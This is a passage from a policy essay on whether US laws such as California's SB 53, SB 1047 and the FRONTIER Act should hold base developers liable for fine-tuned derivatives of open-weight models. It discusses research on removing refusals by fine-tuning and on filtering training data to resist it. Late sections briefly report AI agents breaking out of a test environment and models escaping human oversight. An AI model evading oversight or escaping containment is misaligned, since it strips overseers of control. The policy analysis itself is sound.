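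Under the FRONTIER Act, Oregon could require fine-tuners to keep safeguards in place but could not require them to publish their safety practices or report incidents. That might not matter for the student, because a rule that forbids a specific act is easier for one person to follow than a duty to write a safety framework. For a company like C, disclosure is less of a burden than keeping safeguards in place, but Oregon could require only the safeguards.

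#### An ordinary negligence suit

Both texts preserve negligence law. The Great American AI Act draft expressly mentions the common law, while Section 9 mentions only generally applicable laws and "other requirements", and it bars any state "requirement" on the listed subjects. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, a 2008 case about a heart catheter, the Supreme Court held that a federal bar on state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked negligence claims. But negligence law does not target AI developers, so the families of the 150 victims in the earlier example should still be able to sue A. If they claimed that A had failed to warn the public about what its model could do after fine-tuning, A would have a slightly better argument that the claim was barred, since a warning is a disclosure. Copying the earlier draft's express reference to the common law into Section 9 would remove the doubt.

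Even a clear savings clause does not protect every lawsuit. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a car that had no airbag. The statute preserved common-law liability, but federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among safety devices, and a verdict for the driver would have removed that choice. If the Commerce Department decided that developers should be free not to test fine-tuned copies, A could argue that a jury may not hold it liable for skipping the tests. That argument would be much weaker if the department had never considered the question.

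### The case for a single national rule

Preemption is easier to justify for open-weight models than for most products. A manufacturer can sell one version of a heater in Oregon and another in Florida, but a developer cannot publish a model's weights everywhere except Oregon. If Oregon's rule kept the weights offline, start-ups in Florida would also lose the model, despite having had no vote on the rule. Bullock also argues that the federal government has far more capacity than any state to run a complex regulatory program, such as licensing auditors.

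These are good reasons for Congress to decide how far a base developer must answer for modified models, but they do not justify stopping the states before it does. Bullock thought the Great American AI Act had the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but that its preemption made the draft harmful on balance. Bullock worried mainly about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks grew. Those laws could include a duty toward derivative models. Bullock suggested a narrower preemption, in which Congress would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incidents only where it supplied federal ones.

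Section 9 comes close to that exchange, except in how it treats developers with no federal duties, but it has not ended the opposition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* calls the preemption of state safeguards controversial and objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

### The White House's position

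The Trump administration wants broader preemption. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that called for a single national framework for AI and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order contains no rule on modified models and could not repeal state laws by itself.

The order also asked officials to prepare recommendations for Congress, and the White House published them in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the recommendations would prevent states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, and would still control zoning and their own use of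 AI.

The most important recommendation for modified models is the one The Fulcrum reported, which would spare developers responsibility when a third party misuses a model. Its effect would depend on how Congress wrote it. A narrow rule against punishing developers for other people's conduct would still allow a law like SB 1047, which would have penalized a developer's own carelessness. A broad rule would protect the original developer whenever the harm came through a criminal's use of the model, as it does in nearly every case where someone removes a model's refusals and uses it for an attack. A broad rule could also defeat a negligence suit, which would conflict with the promise to preserve general laws. The two House texts contain no such rule.

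### The Senate talks and the next Congress

In the Senate, a bipartisan group spent the late summer negotiating a bill. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the most likely vehicle for action that year. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on 14 September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

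A federal duty of care would bring back the central idea of SB 1047, but its effect on third-party modification would depend on whether the duty covered versions that other people make. If it did, states would lose little from preemption, because the original developer would already have to consider cheap fine-tuning before releasing its weights. If the duty covered only the model as released, the same bill could leave modified copies outside the federal rule and prevent states from covering them.

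The senators disagreed about how far to go. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election.

In the House, Trahan has so far released only a summary of the updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service. Until then, the July wording of section 9 is the latest available to check against a particular state law.

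Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could also bring a federal standard. For now, states can still add a rule on derivative models, and Oregon could adopt any of the four approaches without conflicting with a federal preemption clause written for frontier AI.

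## The argument for stopping at disclosure, premise by premise

No federal clause has stopped the states from regulating modified models, so their decision to go no further than transparency was a choice. The strongest case for it rests on four claims:

1. A base developer cannot foresee or control what other people do with its model.
2. Making the developer responsible for their versions would deter companies from publishing weights.
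3. Disclosure gives modifiers, users and regulators what they need to act.
4. Existing tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injuries, covers the harm that remains.

These claims come from different people, some of whom would reject the conclusion. Several draw on a study that Governor Newsom requested in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the study. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, his announcement (Governor of California, 2025) called the law "responsive to the recommendations in the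 report".

The report supports starting with transparency much more clearly than it supports stopping there. Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, and they wrote that transparency is "often insufficient" unless someone can verify what companies disclose. MultiState found the principles in their draft surprisingly close to the final version of SB 1047. In a footnote on derivatives, Bommasani and colleagues suggested that lawmakers may want to give the original developer and a downstream modifier different obligations, and they called addressing derivative models "essential for ensuring proportionality". They proposed no rule for doing so, and SB 53 doesn't contain one.

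### Foresight and control

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) starts from the premise that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers of open models may be poorly placed even to track what happens to those models. SB 53's drafters accepted a version of this point. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill's July 2025 text required procedures for monitoring incidents only to the extent that the developer controlled the model.

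A developer does lose control of its model, but only when it releases it. Before then, it can decide what the model learns and whether to publish it. It can also foresee some of what will follow. Company A can know that somebody will remove its model's refusals without knowing which student will do it, and OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss showed that a developer can estimate what such a person would gain.

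The harder question is whether any safeguard a developer puts in place before release still works after third parties modify the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested one method, keeping dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns what it would otherwise have to refuse to share. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of them, they first filtered out text relevant to biological threats, using a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a classifier to check the flagged ones. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing subject, as an attacker might.

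The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of this fine-tuning, which used 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after the main training have had difficulty withstanding more than a few dozen steps. In the study's comparison, filtering outperformed them by more than a factor of ten, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

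The study has limits that matter for the legal argument. The models were small by current standards, and the researchers measured knowledge related to biological threats, which is only a proxy for the ability to help someone build a weapon. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone gave it, for example through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects much less against someone who combines the model with other software, and SB 1047 covered such combinations as a kind of derivative.

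The attacks were also cheap. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, by a common rule of thumb, so the longest attack used roughly 1.2×10^19 FLOP, which would cost about $4 at the prices start-up C paid in the earlier example. A larger model would cost proportionately more to attack, and finding 300 million tokens of relevant text might be harder than paying for the computing. Even so, the study is much better evidence that filtering stops a casual modifier than that it would stop the attacker OpenAI imagined, with a million dollars to spend.

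The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar on a far larger model in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class and reports that the company reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities as fears of AI-powered attacks grew. Moonshot did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data before it released the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor.

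Without the cut, the new model would have gained 57.5 points over the old one, and the cut removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. One likely reason the effect was not larger is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas a model can write good software without knowing any virology. The scores also measure the model as Moonshot trained it, so they do not show how much of the lost ability a modifier could restore with a collection of hacking tutorials.

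A developer can therefore influence what others are able to do with its model, though how much depends on the danger. That fits a duty of reasonable care before release, as in SB 1047, better than no duty or a guarantee. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it reduces catastrophic risk, but a company that had never considered filtering would not break the law by publishing its weights.

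### The cost to open models

A company earns little from most of the people who download its weights, so even a modest legal risk might outweigh its reasons for publishing them. Open-source developers made this argument against SB 1047, and it persists. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an open letter from that summer on the importance of open-weight models. Bommasani and colleagues associate such models with innovation, competition, privacy and science, though they acknowledge that malicious actors may find them easier to misuse.

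Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. If a duty over derivatives led American companies to stop publishing weights, people who wanted to modify a model would start with a Chinese one. California would have trouble enforcing a duty of care against developers in China, so the risk might remain even without the American models.

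SB 1047's supporters answered that the bill was meant to deter unreasonably dangerous releases. This is partly right, but it assumes that companies could tell in advance which releases a court would consider unreasonable. If they couldn't, a cautious company might hold back a lawful model.

Withholding a dangerous model may also achieve less than it appears to. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind those of the best closed models. If that gap holds, a company that keeps its weights private might delay the spread of an ability by about half a year. That delay would help software makers fix flaws before attackers find them. But it is a weaker benefit than preventing the harm, and it has to justify the loss to everyone who would have used the model legitimately.

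The record since the veto can't settle how strong the deterrent would be. SB 1047 never took effect, and the laws that followed contain no duty of care over derivatives, so no company has had to decide whether to publish under one. Meta and Moonshot published the weights of large models in autumn 2026, after SB 53 had come into force. Meta kept Muse Wonder private but did not cite the law as a reason. These decisions suggest that American companies can tolerate disclosure duties, but they are little evidence of how the same companies would respond to SB 1047's duty of care.

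The US government forced one company to withdraw a model in 2026, though the model was closed and no transparency law was involved. On 12 June the Trump administration used export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, the company had to revoke all public access. He criticizes the government for improvising with powers not designed for frontier AI and for denying the company due process.

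The episode slightly weakens the deterrence argument. A company that plans to publish weights already risks sudden intervention by officials, and without a statute it has little idea what would provoke them. A defined duty might reduce that uncertainty. For example, a law could specify which fine-tuning tests a developer must run before release and require nothing more if the model passed. Companies would have less to fear from such a rule than from an open-ended duty of care, although the tests would need regular updating as attacks improved.

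### What other people can do with the information

Bommasani and colleagues argue that when a developer discloses risks and safeguards, this "directly informs" how others in the supply chain should manage safety. According to CalMatters, their March 2025 draft suggested that lawmakers encourage companies to disclose risks and vulnerabilities to developers making their own versions of the models.

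Disclosure could work well for a responsible modifier. Suppose company A reports that its model loses most of its refusals after a few hours of ordinary fine-tuning, even on harmless data. Telephone company B then knows to test its customer assistant before launch and perhaps add a filter. The warning could also help people who work with other companies' models, because models often share weaknesses. If the disclosure is public, journalists, academics and campaigners can read it too, and Bommasani and colleagues say these groups are often the first to notice technological harms.

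SB 53 doesn't require A to publish the sentence that B needs, or to run the test that would support it. A company can also comply while disclosing very little. Bullock, who mostly approves of the law's light touch, gives the example of xAI, whose framework describes its practices only in "cursory and general terms". California has no realistic way to make the company say more.

Companies disclosed little before the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average was 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for the measures taken against them and 15 percent for the effects of models after release. A disclosure law can raise the first two figures by making developers publish what they know. The third is harder to raise for open models, because the developer may not have that information.

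The group therefore proposed collecting some of this information from other sources. Platforms that host models for download could report how often people download them, and companies that run models for others could report how much people use them. These reports might show that a modified model with no safeguards had passed 100,000 downloads, which neither A nor the state would otherwise know. SB 53 places reporting duties on developers but not on the platforms.

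Some readers of a disclosure will be dangerous. The student who removes A's refusals doesn't need a transparency report, but a criminal could use one to find the weakest safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues advise giving early notice of a specific vulnerability to those who can fix it, though A cannot force a repair on copies people have already downloaded.

The information may also reach regulators too late or through another route. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the Hugging Face breach, which fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, became public because the victim announced it on 16 July 2026 and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models were responsible.

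The California report gives an argument for the narrow threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because a flood of minor reports can hide the important ones. Officials would then widen the definition as they learned more. The report also described transparency as a means to accountability. That is a good reason to have begun with disclosure in 2025, but it can't support a decision to stop there, because it also implies that lawmakers should revise the law when they discover what it misses.

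Lawmakers had planned to go beyond disclosure. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed annual outside audits of large developers from 2030, once enough qualified auditors existed. The auditors would have checked whether each developer followed its own safety protocol. The final law omitted the audits, so California kept disclosure without the verification that its expert group had considered necessary.

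### What is left to the courts

MultiState reports that when Senator Wiener announced the expanded SB 53 in July 2025, he ended one message with the words "No liability". The bill did not change victims' existing claims, and officials such as Scott Bessent prefer relying on those claims to adding new rules.

One advantage of tort law over the bills is that it doesn't need to define a derivative in advance. A judge can look at what A knew when it published the weights, what the student changed and what the terrorists did, and decide who was careless. Disclosure laws help. If A's competitors have all promised in published frameworks to test fine-tuned copies, A will struggle to persuade a jury that skipping the test was reasonable.

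But the fourth premise, that tort law can deal with the remaining harm, conflicts with the first, that developers can't foresee or control what others do. A negligence claim normally requires that the harm was foreseeable and that the defendant could have taken reasonable precautions against it. If A could neither have foreseen the harm nor taken such precautions, the families of the 150 victims will lose their case against it. Their remaining claims are against the terrorists, whom they may never find, and the student, who cannot pay.

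A defender of disclosure can respond in two ways. One is to accept that some victims will receive nothing from the developer, as already happens when a criminal with no money misuses a general-purpose tool. The other is to admit that developers can foresee and prevent some of the harm, and to let courts identify which. The second response is more plausible, given the evidence on testing and data filtering, but it means accepting that base developers sometimes owe a duty of care over what others make from their models. The remaining dispute is whether a legislature should define that duty in advance or leave courts to define it after a disaster.

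There are reasons to prefer courts, since judges decide on real facts and a statute from 2024 might have prescribed tests that were useless by 2026. However, nobody knows yet how courts will treat published weights, and the California report by Bommasani and colleagues favored disclosure and verification over "the uncertainties of purely reactive litigation". Its history of the tobacco industry describes how companies that suppressed research ended up in long and expensive lawsuits that better information might have avoided.

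Tort law is also least reliable for the catastrophes that frontier AI laws are meant to prevent, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth.

### Critics who want more than disclosure

By autumn 2026, several of the people behind the transparency laws no longer thought transparency was enough. Twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's party leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, on 16 September in a letter published by ARI (2026). They asked Congress to let the government set mandatory safety standards, to require independent audits and to leave states free to go further. They wrote that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards.

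The signatories included the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, two of SB 53's three sponsors (Encode was then called Encode Justice). Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act and then negotiated the narrower version with Governor Hochul, also signed. His signature shows that he wanted stronger federal rules than the compromise he had accepted in New York. But the letter never mentions modification, derivatives or open weights, so his signature doesn't show that he wanted the deleted rules on distillation and intervening actors back. The letter's examples are models that escaped human oversight and companies that were not fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

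Newsom moved in the same direction. In September, amid alarm over such incidents, he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November. As the announcement from the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), sets out, they would give California several new powers:

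- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more incidents and prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

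None of the recommendations that the governor's office lists is about modified or open-weight models, but some could affect them. A baseline standard for "all AI companies" might cover start-up C, which has no duties under SB 53 on the own-compute reading, and independent testing before deployment might include a fine-tuned copy. The shutdown power would still face the problem that A cannot switch off a file on someone else's computer. The effects would depend largely on the legislation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has said he will work with the Legislature from January to implement the recommendations.

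The same concern with what happens inside the laboratories appears in Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act, which Representative Trahan outlined in November, would add recursive self-improvement as a category of catastrophic risk. Wiener's regret over choosing the narrower law also came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, not after anyone misused a modified model.

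A smaller group of critics worries about what happens after the weights leave the laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's model liability bills go furthest toward making base developers liable for other people's versions. The institute also signed the September letter, so a group can hold both concerns. Hedlin thinks open-weight models have received surprisingly little attention in the safety debate, but wants the government to promote safer American ones. Khawam looks to export controls, which can still work at certain chokepoints after a developer has lost control. Neither remedy requires a general rule making the original developer responsible for derivatives.

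Rules for unreleased models avoid most of the objections to SB 1047's treatment of derivatives. A company that runs its own model on its own servers can monitor it, restrict it and turn it off. Nobody outside the company has changed the model, and no open-source developer loses access if the state requires an audit. A legislator can therefore want more than disclosure for internal models and still believe that a base developer should not be responsible for a copy that someone else fine-tuned. Most of the political pressure in late 2026 was for going beyond disclosure on internal models, and it could produce much stronger frontier laws that treat modified models roughly as SB 53 does.
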